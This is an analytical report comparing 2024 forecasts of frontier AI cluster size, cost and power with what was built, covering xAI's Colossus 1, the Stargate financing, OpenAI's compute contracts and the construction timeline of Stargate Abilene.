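xAI relied most on the turbines in early 2025, after it had doubled the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment then needed up to 278 megawatts, and a satellite image from March 6 shows a second substation that was not quite connected. If the grid was supplying no more than 150 megawatts, the site needed roughly another 130 at full load, not counting cooling. xAI obtained a turbine permit in July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed. Gaffney reports in *The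 data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that disputes over permits and pollution were continuing in September 2026, when dozens of temporary turbines were powering the company's expansion.

The date when the cluster doubled is less clear. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company has said that the second 100,000 chips took about 92 more days. Ninety-two days after September 2 would be early December 2024. Epoch AI gives February 17, 2025, partly because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The 92 days may have started later, or may cover installation only. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips at the end of 2024 if the December date is right, or 100,000 if Epoch AI's date is right.

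The site has grown only modestly since. xAI added about 30,000 newer Nvidia chips in July 2025, which brought Epoch AI's estimate to 276,000 H100-equivalents, 340 megawatts of IT power and a cost of $12.9 billion. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the entire site.

### Cost and power

The chip counts and the construction time come from the company. The power and cost figures are mostly outside estimates.

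Patel and Nishball's figure of 150 megawatts is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,400 watts per chip, which comes to 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips before rounding up. The H100 uses half of the 1,400 watts, and most of the rest goes to processors, network cards and power supplies in its server. Epoch AI's figure is 139 megawatts. Neither figure includes cooling for the building. With Epoch AI's usual 40 percent allowance for overhead, the facility would need about 195 megawatts, well above the utility's 150 megawatts.

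Epoch AI estimates the cluster's capital cost at $5.3 billion in September 2024 and $10.5 billion in February 2025, using its standard price per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's higher price would put the September figure at about $6.8 billion. Patel and Nishball estimated that the servers alone for such a cluster would cost more than $4 billion, which is consistent with either September figure.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates a hardware cost of $7 billion for 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's $10.5 billion estimate includes about $7.2 billion for hardware, so the two agree. Three of the paper's four main authors worked at Epoch AI, however, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates. None of these estimates lists the gas turbines separately, and reusing a factory may have cost less than constructing a new building.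 A total of $5 billion to $7 billion for the first 100,000 chips seems reasonable.

### Was it the largest?

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 put Colossus 1 level with a Google site that attracted far less attention.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, Nebraska | 101,000 | 237 megawatts | $9.0 billion |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 | 139 megawatts | $5.3 billion |
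| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 88,000 | 158 megawatts | $6.0 billion |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | 73,000 | 144 megawatts | $5.5 billion |
| Microsoft Goodyear, Arizona | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $1.5 billion |

Epoch AI previously credited Papillion with 80,000 H100-equivalents and listed Colossus 1 as the record holder from September 2. The October 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* raised the figure to 101,000 and dated it to August 3, a month before Colossus 1 was complete. The order of the two sites remains uncertain, since Epoch AI expects even its better estimates of computing capacity to be off by more than a factor of 1.3 one time in five. Papillion's lead in power is much clearer, as its older Google chips do less computing per watt. The $9 billion estimate is less certain, because Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to Google's own chips as to Nvidia's.

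Microsoft's site at Goodyear, which OpenAI probably used, is the most disputed entry. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described an Arizona campus as Microsoft's largest training cluster. An older Epoch AI list, reproduced on the web page *Power & grid demand*, gives Goodyear 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, shows only one building operating until January 2025, when a second brought the total to 58,000. The two Epoch AI estimates for 2024 differ threefold, which is a lot for such a prominent site. The newer one is probably better because it follows the construction of each building.

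Meta may have had a larger cluster than any of these. In late 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, puts the number at 129,000. Meta had to empty five working data centers to make room, and some chips were as much as 3 kilometers apart, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*. If all 129,000 were running by the end of the year, Meta was ahead of Colossus 1, based on Epoch AI's dates. Epoch AI's list of record-holders does not include this cluster, though its researchers say they have probably missed at least one.

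Google's rank depends on whether its neighboring sites count as one. Papillion, Omaha and Council Bluffs, Iowa, are about 15 miles from each other, too far apart to be a single site under Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb. Patel and colleagues treat them as one regional cluster and expected it to reach a gigawatt by 2026 with a fourth campus in Lincoln. Papillion and Omaha together had about 189,000 H100-equivalents by late November 2024, nearly twice as many as Colossus 1.

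The case for joining them is that signals are delayed much less over 15 miles than across a continent. In standard training, groups of chips process separate batches of data and combine their results before starting the next step, so a slow connection holds up every chip. A signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return through optical fiber. Over 15 miles, the round trip takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Google had also already trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across several data centers.

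Google may not have joined its sites, even though it could. Epoch AI considers it speculative that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses Papillion or Omaha, and some of the chips may have been serving customers. Even nearby sites can be hard to connect. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) that SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 1, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Colossus 1 is the best single-site test of the forecast because its chip count is public and xAI built it for training. The Google sites, if counted as one cluster, are the high-end case.

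### Scoring the 2024 row

The table uses Epoch AI's prices and its usual allowances for overhead.

| | Forecast | Colossus 1, September 2024 | Papillion and Omaha, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 189,000 |
| Capital cost | billions | $5.3 billion | $15 billion |
| Facility power | 100 megawatts | 195 megawatts | 474 megawatts |

Aschenbrenner's projection of **computing capacity** was almost exactly right. His growth rate, counted from August 2022, gives 100,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and xAI reached that number within about a month of that date. Google's joined sites were about three months ahead of his projection.

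Aschenbrenner correctly projected a cost in the "billions," but the actual cost was higher than his assumptions implied. If price-performance had improved by 22 to 35 percent a year, as he assumed, a cluster this size would have cost about $3 billion. Colossus 1 cost about $53,000 per H100, compared with $50,000 per H100-equivalent in his estimate for GPT-4's cluster. The figures show no improvement because he had used the H100 to price the earlier cluster and xAI bought the same chip. Counting the Google sites as one cluster would put the cost above the "billions" range.

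The **power** forecast was too low. Colossus 1 needed 1.5 times the forecast if the utility's figure is right, and almost twice the forecast on Epoch AI's assumptions. Papillion alone would have needed about 284 megawatts. Aschenbrenner's allowance of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent was too small even for the computing equipment.

### How much does the hit prove?

The 2024 row of Aschenbrenner's table provides little evidence about forecasting, because it largely described what companies had already ordered. When he published the table in June 2024, work in Memphis had been under way for more than a month. On June 17, Patel and Nishball wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI and Meta were already racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. They knew about the Memphis factory and were tracking more than 15 data center projects with enough power for a cluster that size. Their estimate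 of 150 megawatts was also closer than his to the actual figure.

Chips or power could have arrived late, and if Epoch AI's newer estimate for Goodyear is correct, Microsoft's site there had far fewer than 100,000 H100s at the end of the year. It was also uncertain how well so many chips would work together. Patel and Nishball calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure after about 26 minutes, even if each network link failed only once in five years. Without a quick way to recover, the cluster would spend more time restarting than training. Meta's use of its cluster for Llama 4 and xAI's report of jobs on more than 150,000 chips suggest that both companies found workable solutions.

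The 2026 row is a harder test of Aschenbrenner's projection because it extended beyond the chip orders already placed. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues knew of plans for clusters of more than 300,000 chips in 2025, about what Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives for that year. Reaching a million H100-equivalents at one site would take another threefold increase.

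## 2025: the $500 billion Stargate announcement and the revised predictions

On January 21, 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The money was meant for many sites, and the partners had not yet raised most of it. If it had been the price of one cluster, it would have fallen well within Aschenbrenner's "hundreds of billions" for 2028.

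### Who was to pay

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the project would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". It named four shareholders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in AI. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The announcement did not give each partner's share, and the companies were still finalizing their agreements.

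Within days, The Information reported that Altman had told colleagues OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion for a 40 percent stake. Oracle and MGX would contribute about $7 billion each, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025), or $7 billion together, according to Data Center Dynamics. The four partners would therefore supply $45 billion to $52 billion, and about half of the first $100 billion would have to come from other investors and lenders. SoftBank was to raise the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). The other $400 billion had no named source.

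Elon Musk wrote that Stargate's main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk owned xAI and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to disparage the project. Altman called the claim wrong and invited him to visit the first site, already under construction in Texas, but this reply did not answer the question about financing. SoftBank had roughly $30 billion in cash, as Fortune noted, and Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities. SoftBank could probably pay its own $19 billion, but raising the full $100 billion depended on lenders and investors who had not yet committed.

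### DeepSeek and the cancelled leases

Within a week, investors were worried instead that such large clusters might be unnecessary. On January 20, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported in its technical paper on V3, R1's base model, that the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which erased almost $600 billion of its market value.

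DeepSeek's $5.6 million was the cost of a training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, and left out earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, for a little under two months. At the $53,000 per chip that Colossus 1 cost, a cluster of that size would cost about $110 million, or 20 times as much as the run. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the $100 million usually given for GPT-4's run. That is still a large drop, but developers would not necessarily want fewer chips, because a company with a big cluster can use the same efficient methods to train a better model.

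The second scare came from the investment bank TD Cowen, whose analysts reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity, and in March that it had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. They attributed this mainly to Microsoft's decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, and they found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft said it still planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year.

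Spending rose in 2025 despite expectations that DeepSeek would shrink the investment boom. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists what the four largest spenders had announced for the year: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. The total was $320 billion, up from about $226 billion in 2024. Not all of this was for AI. Dean estimated that the four companies' purchases of AI servers would rise from about $100 billion to $183 billion. In October, Amazon, Google and Meta raised their plans to a combined total of nearly $290 billion, a fifth more than they had announced at the start of the year.

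### A slower path to 2030

In April, Pilz and colleagues published the first large dataset for measuring how fast clusters had grown. They searched Google for news of AI supercomputers in successive 12-day periods, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each machine by hand. They found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, including only those on a single campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine of the time. They calculated trends from the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's top ten when they started running.

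The performance of these leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Using more chips and using faster ones each contributed a factor of about 1.6. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power by a factor of 2.0, so both doubled roughly every year. The researchers applied these rates to Colossus 1, the leading system in March 2025, whose power they estimated at about 300 megawatts. The last column below gives Aschenbrenner's path for comparison.

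| June of | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost | Aschenbrenner's H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | $14 billion | 1 million |
| 2027 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | $25 billion | 3 million |
| 2028 | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion | 10 million |
| 2029 | 1.3 million | 8 million | 5 gigawatts | $100 billion | 32 million |
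| 2030 | 2 million | 20 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion | 100 million |

The projected $200 billion is only a fifth of Aschenbrenner's trillion, partly because it covers hardware alone. The researchers put the data center itself at another $90 billion, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 3.5. The difference in growth rates matters more. Aschenbrenner's path gives about $6 billion for a complete cluster in March 2025, slightly less than the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus 1, so the two projections start at nearly the same cost. Over the next five and a quarter years, that cost grows 29-fold at the researchers' rate of 1.9 times a year and about 150-fold at Aschenbrenner's rate of about 2.6 times a year.

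Both projections come to about $10,000 per H100-equivalent in 2030, although Aschenbrenner's figure also has to cover the building. They differ in the size of the cluster.

Clusters had grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner assumed partly because training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, as Pilz and colleagues noted. This cannot continue for long, because the largest runs in 2030 would last 16 months at that rate, and developers would probably prefer a bigger cluster to waiting that long. The trend in cluster growth also includes government machines, which grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year. Companies' leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and using their rate would give higher figures for 2030.

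The gap in power is even wider, 9 gigawatts against Aschenbrenner's 100, partly because he assumes a fixed amount of power per H100-equivalent, while the energy efficiency of the leading machines had been improving by a factor of 1.34 each year. The researchers thought a 2-gigawatt machine was feasible in 2028, but they expected 9 gigawatts to be very hard to get at one site, so developers would probably spread their training over several.

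These trends are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that met its definition. It includes few of Google's own chips because the company says little about where they are. The hardware costs could also be wrong by a factor of three. Still, the projection for 2026 is more useful for scoring than "tens of billions". The point halfway between its 2026 and 2027 rows implies a leading cluster of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 770 megawatts and $19 billion of hardware in December 2026.

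### The "AI 2027" spending forecast

In the same month, Dean's forecast appeared as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast is based on chip supply rather than past clusters. Dean expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year.

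| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity, H100-equivalents | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Cost of ownership per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| World spending on AI data centers | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner's world AI investment | | $150 billion | about $270 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |

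Dean began with a higher estimate for 2024 and expected slower growth, and the two forecasts meet at $1 trillion in 2027. His totals are rough, since multiplying new capacity by cost gives $275 billion in 2025 rather than his $400 billion, and $500 billion in 2026 rather than his $600 billion.

The forecast gives no figure for the largest cluster, but at its price of $20,000 each, a million H100-equivalents would cost $20 billion in 2026, within the $15 billion to $22 billion that Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply. Dean also expected the leading company to devote 14 percent of the world's AI computing to its own work between April 2026 and March 2027, and to use 36 percent of that for training. This comes to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as in Aschenbrenner's 2026 cluster, though they might not all be at one site or train the same model.

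### Aschenbrenner's forecasts after one year

*Situational Awareness* was a year old by June 2025. One can check its predictions up to that point by drawing a straight line between its 2024 and 2026 figures on a logarithmic scale and comparing the line with public data.

Aschenbrenner's trend line for the largest cluster reaches about 260,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. By then, Meta and xAI had publicly described training on 100,000 to 150,000 chips, so the forecast looked about twice too high when compared only with confirmed training jobs. The gap was partly due to a lack of information. Colossus 1 already had 200,000 chips, and its July total of 276,000 H100-equivalents was close to the 290,000 on Aschenbrenner's line. Compared with installed capacity, his forecast would have looked on schedule, or at most about three months early.

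The computation used in training runs varied more between developers. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That is almost 20 times as much as GPT-4, close to the 18 times that Aschenbrenner's growth rate implies. But the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, which was still in training that spring, needed only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4, judging by its published size and training data.

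Industry totals were close to or above the forecast. The four largest spenders' $320 billion exceeded the $270 billion his forecast implied for the whole world, though much of it went to ordinary data centers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Morgan Stanley expected chip makers to use 688,000 silicon wafers for AI processors in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, matching the yearly doubling he assumed.

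The predictions were weakest on revenue. Microsoft met the first milestone, $10 billion a year by early 2025, with an annual rate of $13 billion in January. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June. Doubling every six months from $10 billion would have taken the leading company to about $40 billion by early 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so it was roughly half a year behind that pace.

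### How fast could a government go?

In July, Berg and Ho asked what the United States could build if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of national income as it had on the Apollo program, about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year. They calculated that the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, a scale the 2024 projections did not reach until 2030.

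They estimated the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts and noted that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. But the estimate includes a utilization factor of 0.4. A site able to run all its chips at full power would need closer to 18 gigawatts, which would be much harder to supply in one place.

Berg and Ho's estimate depended on plentiful money and political support, which they assumed rather than predicted. That condition has not been met. Their calculation is mainly evidence that chip production alone did not rule out a much larger cluster by 2027. The chips would exist, but they would be divided among many competing owners.

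### OpenAI's trillion dollars of deals

In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate, the new company, had not signed any data center deals in six months. SoftBank and OpenAI had disagreed about where to build, and they had replaced the goal of investing $100 billion immediately with a goal of building one data center by the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. Fortune (2025) reported that this data center would be small. Musk had been more accurate than the announcement on the narrow question of how soon the money would appear.

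OpenAI moved faster outside the joint company. It agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity, and in September the partners named five new sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere in the Midwest. They called all of it Stargate. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* described a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, including the existing site at Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave.

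OpenAI signed or announced several larger deals that autumn, and they bound the two sides to very different degrees.

| Partner | Announced size | What the deal provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion over five years, 4.5 gigawatts | computing services | signed contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | cloud services | signed contract |
| AMD | up to 6 gigawatts | chips, with an option on AMD shares | definitive agreement, delivered in stages |
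| Nvidia | at least 10 gigawatts, up to $100 billion | investment in OpenAI as it installs Nvidia chips | letter of intent |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | chips designed by OpenAI | term sheet |

Oracle will build data centers and sell OpenAI the use of them. The Wall Street Journal's report, as summarized in heise online's *OpenAI and Oracle*, implies payments of about $60 billion a year. Building 4.5 gigawatts would cost between $144 billion and $220 billion at Epoch AI's and Van Nieuwerburgh's prices per gigawatt, depending on which measure of power the companies meant. The $300 billion contract is much larger than this capital cost because it also pays for electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

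Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its customers. OpenAI (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest the money as each gigawatt came into use, starting in the second half of 2026. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have covered between a fifth and a third of the cost of construction. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but the plan became a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

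AMD's agreement was firmer. Frontier Enterprise's *OpenAI to Deploy 6GW of AMD GPUs* calls it definitive and dates the first gigawatt to the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares, almost a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy the first batch of shares with the first gigawatt and later batches as it buys more GPUs, provided AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The highest target is $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The later gigawatts are best treated as options, since OpenAI has a strong incentive to buy them but might not.

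Altman wrote in September that he wanted a factory able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, though he expected it to take years. That output would cost $1.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion a year at the two prices per gigawatt of facility power. The consulting firm Bain estimated the same month that AI would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing it needed, and that revenue would fall $800 billion short.

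### What became of the $1.4 trillion

In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Fortune reported that by February 2026 the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Some of the reduction comes from the shorter period. The figure then rose to $750 billion in July, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. That figure may cover more than the February one because it includes "infrastructure" as well as computing, as *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) pointed out.

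About half of the $1.4 trillion corresponds to signed contracts, and less if deals signed in 2026 are left out. The investment newsletter AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in November 2026, at face value and including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. Public documents do not disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of these contracts, including those with Oracle and Microsoft. The largest contract, with Oracle, appears to be going ahead. Oracle maintained in November 2026 that it was fully funded, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026).

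The $1.4 trillion total is not the cost of a single cluster like the trillion-dollar one Aschenbrenner predicted for 2030. It includes Oracle's prices, which have to cover years of electricity and profit as well as construction. It can also count the same computing twice, because chips from Nvidia or AMD have to be installed in a data center, and OpenAI may already be paying Oracle or Microsoft for that capacity. And it covers equipment that will never all run together, since the chips bought in the first year may be obsolete before the last ones arrive.

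The $500 billion for Stargate is closer to a construction budget, but it covers several sites. Abilene and the five new sites would average at most about 1.2 gigawatts each, even if they accounted for all 7 gigawatts. A site of that size would cost $37 billion to $57 billion at the two prices, again depending on the measure of power. The largest AI program announced in 2025 thus consisted of clusters costing "tens of billions" of dollars each, the range that the 2024 forecasts had given for 2026. Its partners did not expect to finish most of them until after 2026.

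## Stargate Abilene, from groundbreaking to a million H100-equivalents

Abilene, in west Texas, is the first Stargate site and was still the only one known to be running chips in late 2026. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the developers originally planned a cryptocurrency mine there and changed their designs after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site's eight buildings held about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, with 824 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. That date was about four months later than promised, and no company has confirmed that the last two buildings are running.

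### Who owns the site

OpenAI uses the computing power at Abilene, but other companies own almost everything there. Lancium, which is backed by the investment firm Blackstone, owns the land. According to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), a joint venture of the developer Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, owns the buildings. In May 2025, Crusoe announced that the venture would invest $15 billion in the whole campus (Crusoe, 2025). Crusoe also obtained the permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site and bought its turbines, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power and data center projects.

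Oracle owns the chips and rents their computing power to OpenAI. It agreed to lease the site for 15 years, and JPMorgan supplied most of the debt, according to DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. The Stargate company announced at the White House has no financial part in Abilene. The site is older than the announcement, and under the original plan Oracle would have leased it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas, data center campus*.

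Press figures are much higher than Epoch AI's cost estimate. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for Abilene, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*. Adding the $15 billion for the buildings gives $55 billion, compared with $31.2 billion at Epoch AI's standard price and about $40 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's.

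Most of the difference is in the chips. The reported purchase price was $100,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's price is about $54,000 per chip for servers and networking together. Oracle may have paid less than the newspaper reported, the order may have covered more than Abilene needed, or Epoch AI's price may be too low for this site. All three totals are in the "tens of billions", but on a logarithmic scale from $10 billion to $100 billion, $31.2 billion is about halfway and $55 billion is about three-quarters of the way.

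### Promised and delivered

Crusoe (2025) gave the original schedule in March 2025. The first two buildings, with "200+ megawatts", would have power in the first half of 2025, and all eight, with 1.2 gigawatts, would be complete in mid-2026. At 200 megawatts per pair, eight buildings would have only about 800 megawatts, so the two figures use different measures. Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, so the 200 megawatts must be IT power and the 1.2 gigawatts facility power.

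All power figures in the table below are IT power. The operating dates come from Epoch AI, and the promised date for the third and fourth buildings comes from building permits that Cleanview found. Delays are measured from the end of the promised period, with "mid-2026" taken as the end of June.

| Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Promised | Operational | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
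| 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion | first half of 2025 | September 26, 2025 | 3 months |
| 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion | first half of 2025 | December 24, 2025 | 6 months |
| 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion | March 2026 | May 23, 2026 | 2 months |
| 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion | mid-2026 | September 10, 2026 | 2 months |
| 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | mid-2026 | November 1, 2026 | 4 months |

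How late the first two buildings were depends partly on what counts as finished. Crusoe had promised to "energize" them, which means connecting them to power, and Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025. Crusoe may therefore have kept its promise as worded, while OpenAI waited another three to six months for the buildings to fill with working chips. Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 is about 100,000 chips. Particle's *Oracle Denies Reported Delays to OpenAI Data Centers After Shares Fall* reports that an Oracle executive said in December 2025 that the company had delivered more than 96,000.

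Abilene did beat one earlier plan. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI would install 16,000 GB200s by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026, as DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* recounts. A GB200 contains two processors, so 64,000 could mean 128,000 chips as Epoch AI counts them. The site had passed 128,000 by May 2026.

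During its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. The two buildings then in use had opened only that autumn and winter.

Oracle (2025) still gave mid-2026 as the completion date in a September fact sheet, when one building was running. On March 9, 2026, Oracle wrote that the rest of the campus was progressing as planned, but less than three weeks later Crusoe (2026) gave the completion date as the end of 2026. A May 2025 presentation by Lancium, the landowner, projected 1.2 gigawatts online by the end of 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, a newsletter article highly critical of OpenAI and Oracle. Measured against that presentation, Abilene was ten months late. However, Crusoe was already saying mid-2026 by then, so Lancium may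 have meant the power supply and not finished data centers.

Abilene could have reached a full gigawatt by mid-2026 only in facility power, which is about 1.43 times its IT power. At that ratio, six buildings need about 885 megawatts, and the seventh takes the site past a gigawatt. By Epoch AI's dates, the site passed that mark at the start of November, four months late.

That last date is the least well supported in the table. Oracle confirmed on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, but it gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI based its estimate for the eighth building on the third. The eighth looked roughly the same in March 2026 as the third had in September 2025, and Epoch AI believed the third had opened seven months after that, in April. It has since moved the third building's opening to late May, which makes the gap eight months and puts the eighth building in late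 November. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reports that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June, which would push the estimate to December. Abilene may therefore have reached a million H100-equivalents only around the end of the year, and the confirmed figure is 764,000.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a "potential" expansion of 600 megawatts next to the eight buildings. Later reports put it at 800 or 900 megawatts, probably because they used other measures of power. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the two companies had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs (Babu and Singh, 2026, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*).

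Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" but did not contradict its main point. It defended the progress of the original eight buildings and a separate agreement for 4.5 gigawatts at other sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), a Bloomberg reporter then clarified that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease and that the larger agreement remained on track.

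OpenAI and Oracle seem to have abandoned the expansion at different times and for different reasons. The Information reported that OpenAI had declined the extra capacity several weeks earlier, and that Oracle had planned to build it for another customer before it also withdrew.

OpenAI decided against the expansion mostly because of timing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that power for the new buildings was at least a year away and that OpenAI wanted to put Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in a different data center. The chips alone would not explain the decision, because a building finished in 2027 could have housed them too. OpenAI also had alternatives that looked at least as quick. Developers expected to hand over the first buildings at two other Texas sites in late 2026, while Crusoe does not expect power in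 the first expansion building until mid-2027. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity in other locations.

Oracle probably did not take the capacity because of financing problems. According to Where's Your Ed At, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft came to take it because lenders were uncomfortable providing more funding for computing destined for Oracle. Microsoft is a much safer borrower. Meta had also considered leasing the site, with help from Nvidia, which wanted to keep out chips from its competitor AMD. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, since several large companies were interested.

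Crusoe announced the Microsoft project on March 27, three weeks after Bloomberg's story. It consists of two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of IT power, and a 900-megawatt gas plant. The project is next to the original campus, which Microsoft was once meant to rent on OpenAI's behalf.

Epoch AI cites the episode as proof that plans can change even after construction begins. This is true of the campus as a whole, but OpenAI had never signed the expansion lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. OpenAI kept all eight buildings that were under construction, and the wider complex should still reach its planned 2.1 gigawatts.

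The change matters more for the size of the largest cluster. The expansion would have given OpenAI's site 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, at a cost of roughly $47 billion to $57 billion at Epoch AI's price. Without it, the site is limited to 824 megawatts. The rest belongs to a different operator, so the combined capacity of the two neighboring sites does not give either developer a larger cluster for training.

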